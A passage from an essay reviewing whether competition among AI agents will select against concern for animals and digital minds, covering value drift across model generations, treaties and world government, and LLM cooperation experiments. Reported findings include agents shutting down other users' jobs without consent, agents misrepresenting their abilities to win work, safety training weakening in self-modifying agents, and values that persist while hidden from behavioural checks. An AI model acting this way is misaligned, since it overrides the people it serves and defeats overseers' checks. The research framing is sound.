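| 5% | 19.0% | 0.09% | 18.9% |

The checks help founders who want their own values to prevail if the checks prevent more loss to drift than they take away in growth. Spending 5% of output on them lowers annual growth by one percentage point, but here it also reduces the yearly loss to drift by 2.9 points. After 100 years of continuous growth, systems that share the careful founders' values control nearly seven times as many resources as systems that share the careless founders' values.

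But by then the careless firm as a whole is 2.7 times as large as the careful one. Systems with the careful founders' values control about 24% of what the two firms own, and systems with the careless founders' values control under 4%. Systems with values that neither group of founders intended control the other 72%.

The careful founders would do slightly better to spend 3% of their output and let almost 0.4% of their resources drift each year. Raising spending from 3% to 4% would lower growth by 0.2 points and reduce drift by slightly less than that. So even agents who care only about preserving their values would choose imperfect copying.

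These results assume that systems with new values keep working for the firm. If they left and took their resources, the careless firm would grow at only 17% and the careful one at 18.9%, so competition between the firms would favor checking. But the departed systems could keep growing outside both firms.

The 5% cost may be a large overestimate for a big firm, which can verify one design and run a million copies of it. The firm could then lose more by waiting for the results than by paying for the checks, especially if rivals release new designs every few weeks.

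A weakness in the argument is that selection can favour low fidelity only if agents pass on their indifference to fidelity fairly reliably. The careless firm stays ahead only if its successors keep skipping the checks, whatever else they come to want. But a successor that acquired a definite aim would have good reason to start checking that its own successors shared it.

### Goal modules, possible minds and coherence

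There are several general arguments that AI systems will keep their values without much trouble. For instance, if an AI had its goal in one component and its knowledge and planning in others, engineers could improve the others without changing the goal. According to the essay, today's systems are too messy for this, and preserving a component labelled "utility function" (a rule for scoring outcomes) would not guarantee that the system still served the same values. The parts that learn might acquire aims of their own. A goal such as reducing suffering also depends on what the system counts as suffering, which may change as it learns.

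That objection is stronger against current systems than future ones. Engineers who badly wanted to keep an AI's values unchanged might find ways to separate its goals from its knowledge. But if such systems performed somewhat worse than systems that mix the two, their owners would again have to give up some growth to keep their values unchanged.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can have almost any final goal, which seems to imply that some minds could care about digital suffering and still succeed at any level of competition. Even if such minds are possible, they may not be as likely to come into existence as other minds, because agents with some goals may find it harder to design successors that share those goals.

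Coherence theorems are mathematical results about how agents must choose to avoid wasting resources. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and three pence less. Under certain assumptions, agents avoid such losses only if they act as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorems don't require an agent to care which values its successors hold, so they don't seem to show that competitive agents will all have a fixed goal and guard it closely. As the author points out, an agent that wants its successors to be numerous and influential, whatever else they value, is also maximising something, and its goal is easier to achieve.

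The author is less convincing on surveillance. AI systems might inspect one another's minds and so enforce shared values much better than people can. The author replies that the most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their citizens think. But the countries that try hardest can't read minds, and they may be weaker for other reasons.

### Values under further training

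Copying a finished model's file preserves its values exactly, at almost no cost. The values may change when a company trains the model further or builds a new one. Researchers have begun to measure how well values persist in these cases, mostly in small models and without trying to protect the values they measured. An advanced AI that tried to preserve its values might therefore do much better than these results suggest.

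The experiment closest to the concerns of animal advocates found that further training can greatly weaken values a model has learned. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. After further training on up to 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. After the same amount of training on coding instead, it scored 65.2%, which is not significantly different from its starting score.

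Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers, lowered the score more with only 1,500 examples, to 15.4% with general helpfulness tasks and 30.3% with coding. None of the training was meant to make the model care less about animals. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model got worse overall, since the first helpfulness-trained version's score on control questions also fell, from 56% to 22%.

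How well a model's values survive further training depends partly on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions that divide the two parties, then trained each copy again. When the second round used example answers, it overrode the first, and a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to the middle. When it used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, an even mixture left the copies close to where the first round had left them. With some methods that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring certain copies back to the middle.

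*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that models acquire their values early in training on example answers, and that later training on preferences changes those values little. The results for compassion show that later stages can change values more.

Models that give the same answers can also differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues partly undid the last round of training in some of their models. In models trained in two rounds, about half the answers flipped if the last round had reversed an earlier preference, but almost none did if it had confirmed one. A firm can't tell these cases apart just by asking a new system what it values, so thorough verification would cost more than a questionnaire.

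Agents that modify themselves are closer to those in the selection argument. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that change their own models, memory, tools and workflows. The effects of their safety training could weaken as they made these changes, even in agents built on leading models, and extra instructions only partly helped.

### Models that learn from other models

Publicly shared models already form family trees, in which one model is adapted from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that a model often keeps its parent's licence, language and task, though all of these can change. These traits are not values, but values can also pass between models. Sometimes this happens through data unrelated to those values, which researchers call subliminal learning.

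Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one preference through ten generations. They trained a copy of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, used that copy's numbers to train the next, and so on. When they asked the models to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

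After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. At that pace almost nothing would remain after a hundred generations. But the decline seemed to be slowing, and ten generations are too few to show whether it would level off. The figures are averages over three chains, and the researchers chose two of the three starting models because those two produced plenty of usable numbers. Vo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roe and colleagues in which most of seven other traits faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training.

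A model could also keep the preference without showing it. When the researchers removed the standard instructions they had used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Yet its internal activity still differed from the original model's in much the same direction as that of the first owl-loving models. Adding this difference to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers at the strongest setting. Checking only a successor's behaviour can therefore miss a value it still has.

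Preferences transfer much less between models from different families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran similar tests with other small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, the student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than every comparison student did in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. This happened in 14% of runs when teacher and student came from different model families, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

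Liu and colleagues found a similarly large loss of preferences when they trained smaller models on their teachers' answers to reasoning and maths questions. Teachers with opposite preferences were 63 points apart on average, but their students were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart.

A much better successor may well have a new architecture, so fewer of an agent's values would carry over by accident when it had the most to gain from replacing itself. But an agent that cared about its values would teach them to its successor openly, as people teach their children, rather than rely on accidental transmission through lists of numbers.

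Rare values face an extra risk when a model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, because the sample may not include them. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that in a simple model this loss follows the mathematics of genetic drift. If each generation learns from n samples, diversity (the chance that two random samples differ) falls on average by a fraction 1/n each generation. In a test with real networks, an image generator that learned only from its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

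Adding a few samples from the original data each generation prevents most of this loss. In the simple model, one original sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more samples. If the item appears in a fraction p of the original data, the chance that m samples include it at least once is about 1 − e^(−mp). For a concern that appears in one text in 10,000, it would take about 10,000 original texts per generation to have even a 63% chance of including it.

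An unchanging archive could therefore partly replace Assadi's resets without making a system forget what it has learned. It would have to contain enough about animals or digital minds, and each generation's developers would have to keep using it. Gilestro models how knowledge and behaviour are lost by chance. If competition also worked against concern for digital minds, the archive would act like the steady flow of converts in the earlier example. The concern would survive at a share that depended on how strongly each generation learned from the archive.

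## What could prevent competition from deciding the future

An agent that copies its values perfectly can still lose ground to agents that grow faster. Preserving concern for digital minds therefore also requires something that stops competition or makes it harmless. Assadi describes three possible barriers. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have unwanted long-run effects. Independent powers could agree among themselves to avoid such practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors and still keep what it has.

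### A world government

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly wherever people or their successors live, including in space. In the economy of AI workers, it could order every owner to check for suffering programs and shut down any they found. Everyone would then grow at 4% a year, so the concerned agents would stop falling behind.

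Such a government could form by consent. Global organisations can offer only weak incentives at present. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. But countries have voluntarily adopted similar rules on human cloning, and Hanson has suggested that national elites may merge into a global one that gradually comes to govern. An unforeseen movement might also unite the world. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600, asked who might rule all of the Middle East and North Africa, would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

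Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from about 15%, roughly China's or the United States' share, to 95%. The replicator equation implies that this would take about 47 years if the country grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else, and about nine years if it grew 50 points faster. A country that could block nuclear missiles when nobody else could might dominate with a much smaller economic lead. Weapons can also protect weaker countries, though. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

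The main reason to doubt that a world government would form is that no state has ever ruled the world. There have always been several large units, although the largest have kept growing, from single cells to ant colonies and from bands of foragers to superpowers, and one could extrapolate that trend to a single unit. An AI boom might reach many countries at about the same time. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, there would still be nearly all of the Earth's remaining habitable lifetime for competition to undo its work.

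### Agreements among independent powers

People sometimes restrain competition without any government. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on the fishing community of Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s its members limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched one another and settled their own disputes. On a much larger scale, countries cooperated to limit the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

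Even rational parties can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them, and Assadi takes two reasons from the political scientist James Fearon. One is that the parties have different information. If two states agreed on each side's chance of winning a war, they could divide what they were fighting over in that proportion and avoid the destruction of war. But a state often can't prove its strength without reducing it. For example, the United States would struggle to show that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would help an attacker. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, might eventually help, and so might reliable lie detectors, but technology could just as well make deception easier.

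The other reason is that promises between states are hard to enforce. Suppose two states agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so the second hands over 60% of the disputed territory. The first is now stronger and can demand more next year. If the second expects this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

One remedy is to require a deposit. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining a climate treaty pay a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they break the rules, and Assadi thinks the idea could work for other agreements. In the worker economy, an agent that secretly ran suffering programs would grow at 5% a year instead of 4%. Even if it lost a deposit worth 10% of its resources when caught, it would still end up with more than if it had complied, provided it had cheated for more than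 about eleven years. The deposits also need a holder that none of the parties can rob or corrupt.

Rivals could instead jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to trust software that the other had helped to write. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent to experts, shows how risky that is. In 2015 the organisers asked for a program to help verify nuclear disarmament. It would compare measurements of an object with those of a trusted reference and report only whether the object was a warhead. The winning entry changed the number of bytes the program analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material would pass. A country could then take credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

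Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems would coordinate almost perfectly. Some futurists expect this because the systems could show each other their code and rewrite themselves to keep their promises. But if they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code no better than we understand our own brains. An agreement to protect digital minds would also be harder to verify than an arms treaty, because inspectors can measure fissile material but have no instrument that detects suffering in a program.

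Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted similar things, and Assadi gives several reasons why they might. People usually value each additional dollar less as they get richer, so rich parties have less to gain from a fight. AI agents need not share this trait, however. Some political disputes may be about facts that research could settle. Moral views might also converge, either because there are moral truths to discover or because people who think carefully about their values reach similar conclusions.

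Even near-universal agreement may not be enough to prevent competition from deciding the future. If agents with 1% of all resources stay outside the agreement and grow at 5% a year while everyone else grows at 4%, the outsiders will own half of all resources after about 460 years. The other agents would need some way to make the outsiders join.

AI developers are already having trouble coordinating, on a far smaller scale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace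 the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A joint slowdown could achieve more, but it may be illegal. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But competition discourages companies from doing that, as senior employees of several AI companies had said in a joint statement in July. These events concern a few firms over a few months, so they are poor evidence about whether agreements could hold in the long run.

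### Defence, attack and distance

If attackers nearly always lose, a society can grow slowly, spend its resources on what it cares about, and keep what it has without anyone needing to agree to anything. Assadi compares this to the history of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time farmers had no ships that could reach the Andamanese, some of whom still live by foraging.

In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, and distance might then offer the same protection permanently. A society could compete hard until then and afterwards live as it liked, as Shulman's Eudaimonians plan to do, but only if its members were willing to wait that long.

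Nobody knows whether technology will favour defence in the end. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks it probably will, but raised vacuum decay as a possible threat that no local defence could stop. In this hypothetical event, empty space collapses into a more stable state, and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, no region would be safe unless somebody policed all the others.

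Distance could also make competition worse. If nobody can dislodge a settler, whoever reaches a site first keeps it, so strong defence increases the reward for expanding quickly. Suppose careful settlers stop 100 light-years from home and their rivals go on to 1,000 light-years in every direction. The careful settlers hold a thousandth of the settled volume. They can protect their values and every program they run, but they have no say over the other 99.9%.

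Selection can continue inside a region even if its borders are secure. If many agents compete there, those who grow fastest still gain on their neighbours, so each region would need its own authority or agreement to prevent this. Even a united humanity might eventually meet another civilisation, and Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem would then start again.

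### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi combines the three barriers into a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | no world government and no strong coordination)

He doesn't argue for particular numbers. For illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government forms. If none does, suppose there is a 60% chance that coordination is too weak and, if it is, a 50% chance that defence has no lasting advantage. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. These figures are conditional on humanity surviving and keeping control of its AI systems. If there is a 10% chance that it dies out or loses control, the bound falls to about 19%.

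The result is only a lower bound because a barrier could exist without preventing competition. For example, a world government might decide to allow it.

To dismiss an evolutionary future, one has to be confident that at least one barrier will hold. Someone who gives each of the three barriers an 80% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 0.8% on the chance of an evolutionary future. Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the barriers are not independent. Technology that made lying easy would hamper both a voluntary world government and a treaty, so the failure of one would make the failure of the other more likely. Strong defence makes world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong.

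The formula also assumes that competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future if all three barriers are missing. Assadi presents the bound for people who accept this assumption, but it is a strong one. Competition can continue indefinitely without selecting among final values if strategy-stealing works, or if differences in growth are too small to have an effect before expansion ends.

Competition can produce an evolutionary future without changing anyone's values. Settlers might burn star systems to keep up with one another and end up with a future none of them wanted, even if they all kept their original values. The chance of an evolutionary future and the chance of selection among values therefore need separate estimates. Suppose that, if all the barriers are missing, competition has an 80% chance of taking the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen and a 40% chance of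 selecting among moral values. The bound is then about 17% for an evolutionary future (0.21 × 0.8) and about 8% for selection among values (0.21 × 0.4). Advocates for animals and digital minds should care mostly about the smaller number, which can't be determined from Assadi's three barriers alone.

### Changing what evolution rewards

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. He considers two ways to protect agents who enjoy life from agents who only maximise their own growth. The first is to prevent growth-maximisers from ever appearing. He rejects this because values would keep varying even with error-free copying. A society could perhaps stop this variation by banning experiment and change, but he considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

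The second is to change which traits succeed. Laws and institutions already do this, so Bostrom denies that it would amount to helping the unfit. Because an outright ban on everything that threatens valuable ways of life would be costly, he prefers taxes and subsidies. If a government in the worker economy took 2% of the indifferent agents' yearly growth, or 0.09 units in the first year, and gave it to the concerned agents, both groups would grow by 4.9% a year, instead of 5% for the indifferent agents and 4% for the concerned ones. The concerned agents would keep their 10% share for as long as the tax lasted.

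A free market would probably not produce this result by itself. Bostrom notes that if a million people all want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution hardly matters and spend the money on something else. Faster-growing agents might also use their wealth to steal from others or buy laws in their favour.

A local government could impose the tax, but its territory would then grow by 4.9% a year instead of the 5% possible elsewhere. If it started equal in size to an untaxed rival, it would have about 27% of their combined resources after a thousand years. Selection would then act on governments instead of agents. The tax also does nothing to protect the programs that indifferent agents run. Protecting those would require a rule that slowed the territory's growth to 4%, and its share would then fall to 27% in about a century. Bostrom adds that governments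 that foresee the decline may give up such policies long before a rival overtakes them.

A singleton has no rivals, so it does not have to grow quickly. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Much of what Assadi calls strong coordination would therefore count as a singleton too, and the two disagree less than they seem to. They do differ over defence. Assadi thinks a secure society could ignore its competitors, but Bostrom would call it a disaster if such a society survived while others took nearly everything else.

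A singleton would find it hard to control space colonies that might be too far away to punish. Bostrom suggests sending out only settlers who fundamentally want to obey the singleton's basic laws and who will make sure their successors want the same. With no competitor to beat, the singleton would lose little by waiting to settle space until it knew how to guarantee this. Its control over the colonies would then depend on how faithfully the settlers' values passed from one generation to the next.

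### Decay and oppression

Hanson thinks stopping competition may be worse than letting it continue. In *On Evolved Values* he warns that a government strong enough to stop evolution could leave a civilisation that slowly decays, keeping its old values while its influence declines. Such a government would also succeed only until humanity met aliens who had kept expanding. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) he observes that some kinds of system innovate and grow with time while others decay and die, and that global governance might increase decay in the world as a whole. As Assadi explains it, firms, legal systems and software all seem to deteriorate with age, and a world government would have no competitors to keep it effective.

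The comparison with firms is suggestive but far from conclusive. Most firms eventually fail, but competition and changing markets contribute to that, and a singleton would have no competitors. A worse possibility is that it would stagnate and survive. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state's economy and science could stagnate without the state falling behind, since it would have no rivals. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them, and its subjects would have no better-run country to compare it with. Hanson came to see incompetence as the lesser danger, writing in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he should have worried most about a capable world government with bad values.

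Carlsmith worries about the harm that controls on competition could do. Holding back agents with an inherent advantage might mean limiting reproduction, technology, military power or the settlement of space, and forbidding anyone to create minds with certain values. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. The results could include totalitarian rule, as well as the more ordinary failings of guilds and monopolies, such as incompetence, sameness and an end to discovery. People who call for more control usually imagine the version they favour, but they may get a different one. Control might also fail, because selection acts at many levels at once and a controller would have to foresee threats from within its own ranks. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint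 on competition, at least against locust-like values.

How dangerous a singleton would be depends partly on how much it has to forbid. Taking 2% of some agents' growth is a mild policy, and Bostrom imagines a minimal singleton that barely disturbs its inhabitants and leaves them free to experiment. But even a mild tax works only if nobody anywhere can opt out. The singleton would need the means to find and stop defectors, and a later ruler could use them for other purposes. Bostrom concedes that creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent global oppression, and he leaves open which policies make sense today.

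Assadi also cautions that if competition shapes history more than leaders do, leaders' decisions may not be able to stop it. He thinks promoting agreements among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. Agreements would leave other societies in existence if one turned out badly, but they would also give each society a reason to cheat.

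## Which moral values competition might favour

Hanson and Bostrom expect that if no government, treaty or natural barrier holds competition back, agents that spend resources on others will lose ground. But people descend from creatures that competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years, and most people still love their friends and keep their promises. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition produced these values and could produce something like them among AIs.

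### How competition produces cooperation

A cooperating group can usually beat individuals, so drives that hold groups together tend to spread. Millidge explains affection and friendship this way, since a creature with friends has help in bad times. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Human societies later turned such drives into ideas like duty, honour and justice, which they could teach to children. Cooperation has evolved many times in unrelated species, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might invent similar values for similar reasons.

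Hanson treats charity and morals as luxuries of the "dreamtime", while Millidge thinks spare resources mostly let values drift at random. They may be right about different values. Loyalty to allies probably helped our ancestors survive, but it is much harder to see how concern for chickens could have helped them.

Millidge also argues that fierce competition doesn't make everyone the same. Plankton compete at the edge of subsistence in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. One reason is that an organism can't spend the same energy on two abilities. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, which helps rarer species.

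Workers that use different methods can still share the same values, though. Selection has shaped all the many kinds of plankton to reproduce. An AI economy could likewise contain millions of kinds of worker, none of which cares about suffering. The workers might not even be varied. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for every token, and in eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. But agents in that market could get ahead only by writing less, and real economies offer many more ways to get ahead.

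### Equal power and gains from trade

Cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The first condition Millidge gives is roughly equal power, since a dictator has no need to get along with anybody. Power needn't be exactly equal, because the most powerful agent can still be weaker than the others combined. If one AI firm holds 20% of all resources and twenty others hold 4% each, any six of the small firms together hold more than the large one.

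Copying makes this condition harder to meet. A human politician has to win allies one at a time, and they may leave. One commenter on the talk pointed out that an AI with more chips can run more copies of itself, which then seek more chips. A bloc of these copies could come to control more than half of all resources without compromising with anyone.

Agents also need something to gain from one another. Millidge worries that AIs with a single goal would have less to trade than people, who want many things at different times. This seems a smaller problem, because an AI that only wants paperclips and one that only wants staples can still swap iron for factory time. Another commenter noted that they could merge into one agent that weights each goal by its original bargaining power.

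Agents that are too alike can have more trouble sharing a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the same model had to divide up a shared resource. Groups running on one model, Sol, completed an average of 6 of 8 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so they crowd onto one option and leave another unused.

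### Memory and reputation

Cooperation benefits agents when they expect to meet again and remember what happened last time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

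Repeating the game can make cooperation the better strategy. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so a match lasts five rounds on average, and each player stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 10 points. Defecting from the start earns an average of 7, with 3 points from the first round and 1 from each later round, of which there are four on average.

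The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play. They then used the replicator equation to calculate what would happen if the better-scoring models became more common. In the table, 0% is the score when everyone defects and 100% is the score when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
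|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent record | 32% | not calculated |
| New partners, with their record and their partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation was rare in single rounds, and selection removed most of it. Under three of the other sets of rules, selection made cooperation almost universal. Reputation was much less effective at promoting cooperation. Models that changed partners every round cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

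That matters because many dealings in a large economy are between strangers. Millidge expects AIs to remember one another's conduct far better than people do, perhaps for ever. But an AI that cheats and can copy itself can also start again under a new name. Some cheats also do well before anyone finds out. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work.

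Large anonymous groups are the hardest case. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models wrote strategies for three games in advance. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy others who scored better. Agents couldn't communicate and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

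In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, depending on the game. These groups scored 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible total to the best, while groups of four scored 57% to 91%.

The payoffs in one of the games, the public goods game, help explain the gap. Each player can keep one unit or put it in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also think that small groups help cooperation because some of them consist entirely of cooperators and do so well that others copy them. If half of all users are cooperative, 1 in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperators, compared with about 1 in 18 billion billion groups of 64.

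Mistakes weaken cooperation too. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each simulated population had twelve agents, four of each kind, and higher-scoring agents left more copies until one kind took over. Across twelve combinations of model and prompt, aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the 500 runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When one move in ten flipped at random, they won between 14% and 40%.

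When eight of the twelve members started out aggressive and moves could flip by error, aggressive agents won 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have given them 67%, and they did better than that in only three of the twelve combinations. The errors mostly removed the cooperators' advantage without giving aggressive agents one.

The results also varied widely between models. Pilgrim and colleagues report that Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among agents built on GPT-4o. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company behind a model predicted the outcome better than the model's generation did, though this could partly reflect how well each model turned its strategies into code.

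### Communication

Millidge expects AIs to have a large advantage in communication, because one model might pass its internal states directly to another instead of putting them into words. Today's agents mostly send messages, and they don't use them very well.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different person with a single agent that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had agents running jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result when they couldn't communicate and 30% when they could. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64%.

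Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models shut down or scaled back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If companies chose agents by their teams' overall results, they might therefore select against respect for other people's work.

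The failures were often easy to fix. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. Three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The study didn't select among agents, so it mostly shows how badly agents can coordinate before anyone tries to improve them.

### What short games can show

All these experiments show that the same models can behave very differently under different rules. The evolutionary ones also show that selection can spread cooperation as well as destroy it. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen over centuries. Tewolde and colleagues selected among six finished models, and Willis and colleagues among strategies that models had already written, so no agent could develop a new motive. The models' training data probably also included a great deal about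 the prisoner's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues suggest as one reason the models did best at that game.

Groups with similar totals can also differ in how their members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for people in repeated dilemmas and found a mismatch between group behaviour and individual agents' behaviour.

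In the games of Tewolde, Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar, every player can affect the others' scores. The most important omission for animals and many digital minds is a being that is affected by the players' moves but cannot make any of its own.

### Strategic cooperation and care

Millidge's remaining condition is limited computing power. People rarely calculate whether a particular theft would benefit them. They follow the rule "thou shalt not steal", which usually keeps them out of trouble and takes almost no thought. An AI with enough computing power could calculate the benefit of stealing each time. Millidge thinks such AIs might still cooperate, perhaps always, but would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

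Poverty could restore this condition. A copied worker that earns barely enough to rent its hardware can't afford long calculations, so it would have to rely on simple rules. But simple rules aren't necessarily kind. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalised agents for thinking, the rules that spread were to answer without working anything out.

One commenter on the talk thought that even learned rules of cooperation differ fundamentally from care. Someone who values a friend for the friend's own sake will still do so when the friendship stops being useful, while someone who has only learned that friendliness is useful will drop the habit. The commenter compared such a rule to asking one's parents for lifts, which is useful in childhood but soon abandoned when people grow up. Evolution made humans value friendship for its own sake, but a sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to act like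 a friend without valuing friendship.

The experiment by Tewolde and colleagues fits this objection well. The models usually justified cooperating at least partly by their own scores, and most of them defected almost every time when cooperation didn't benefit them. Even when nearly all of those models cooperated, they apparently did so to earn points and not because they valued cooperation.

If AIs can read one another's code or internal states, an agent that would never betray its partners is safer to deal with than one that keeps reconsidering whether to betray them. Selection might then favour real loyalty over faked loyalty. But partners would check for loyalty to themselves, and would have no particular reason to check how an agent treats animals.

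Millidge mostly accepted the criticism, agreeing that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans. Another commenter made a similar point about companies. They have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody needs to care about them for their own sake, and a world containing only companies would be dead however well they cooperated.

### Compassion for the powerless

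Tomasik expects competition to strengthen reciprocal altruism among powerful agents, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will last. He thinks it will probably fade if Hanson's Malthusian scenario is right, making it a brief exception in a long history of egoism.

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows why competition might favour altruism towards those who can reciprocate but not towards those who can't. Suppose one player can only cooperate. The other can then earn 3 points per round by defecting, or 15 over five rounds, compared with 10 for cooperating. A longer match increases the gain from exploitation, and a better memory doesn't help a victim that can't respond. Mediators and contracts, the remedies that worked best for Tewolde and colleagues, require both sides to be able to agree to them.

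Human history gives little reassurance. A commenter on Millidge's talk observed that people developed kindness mostly among others of similar power. They have treated other species far worse.

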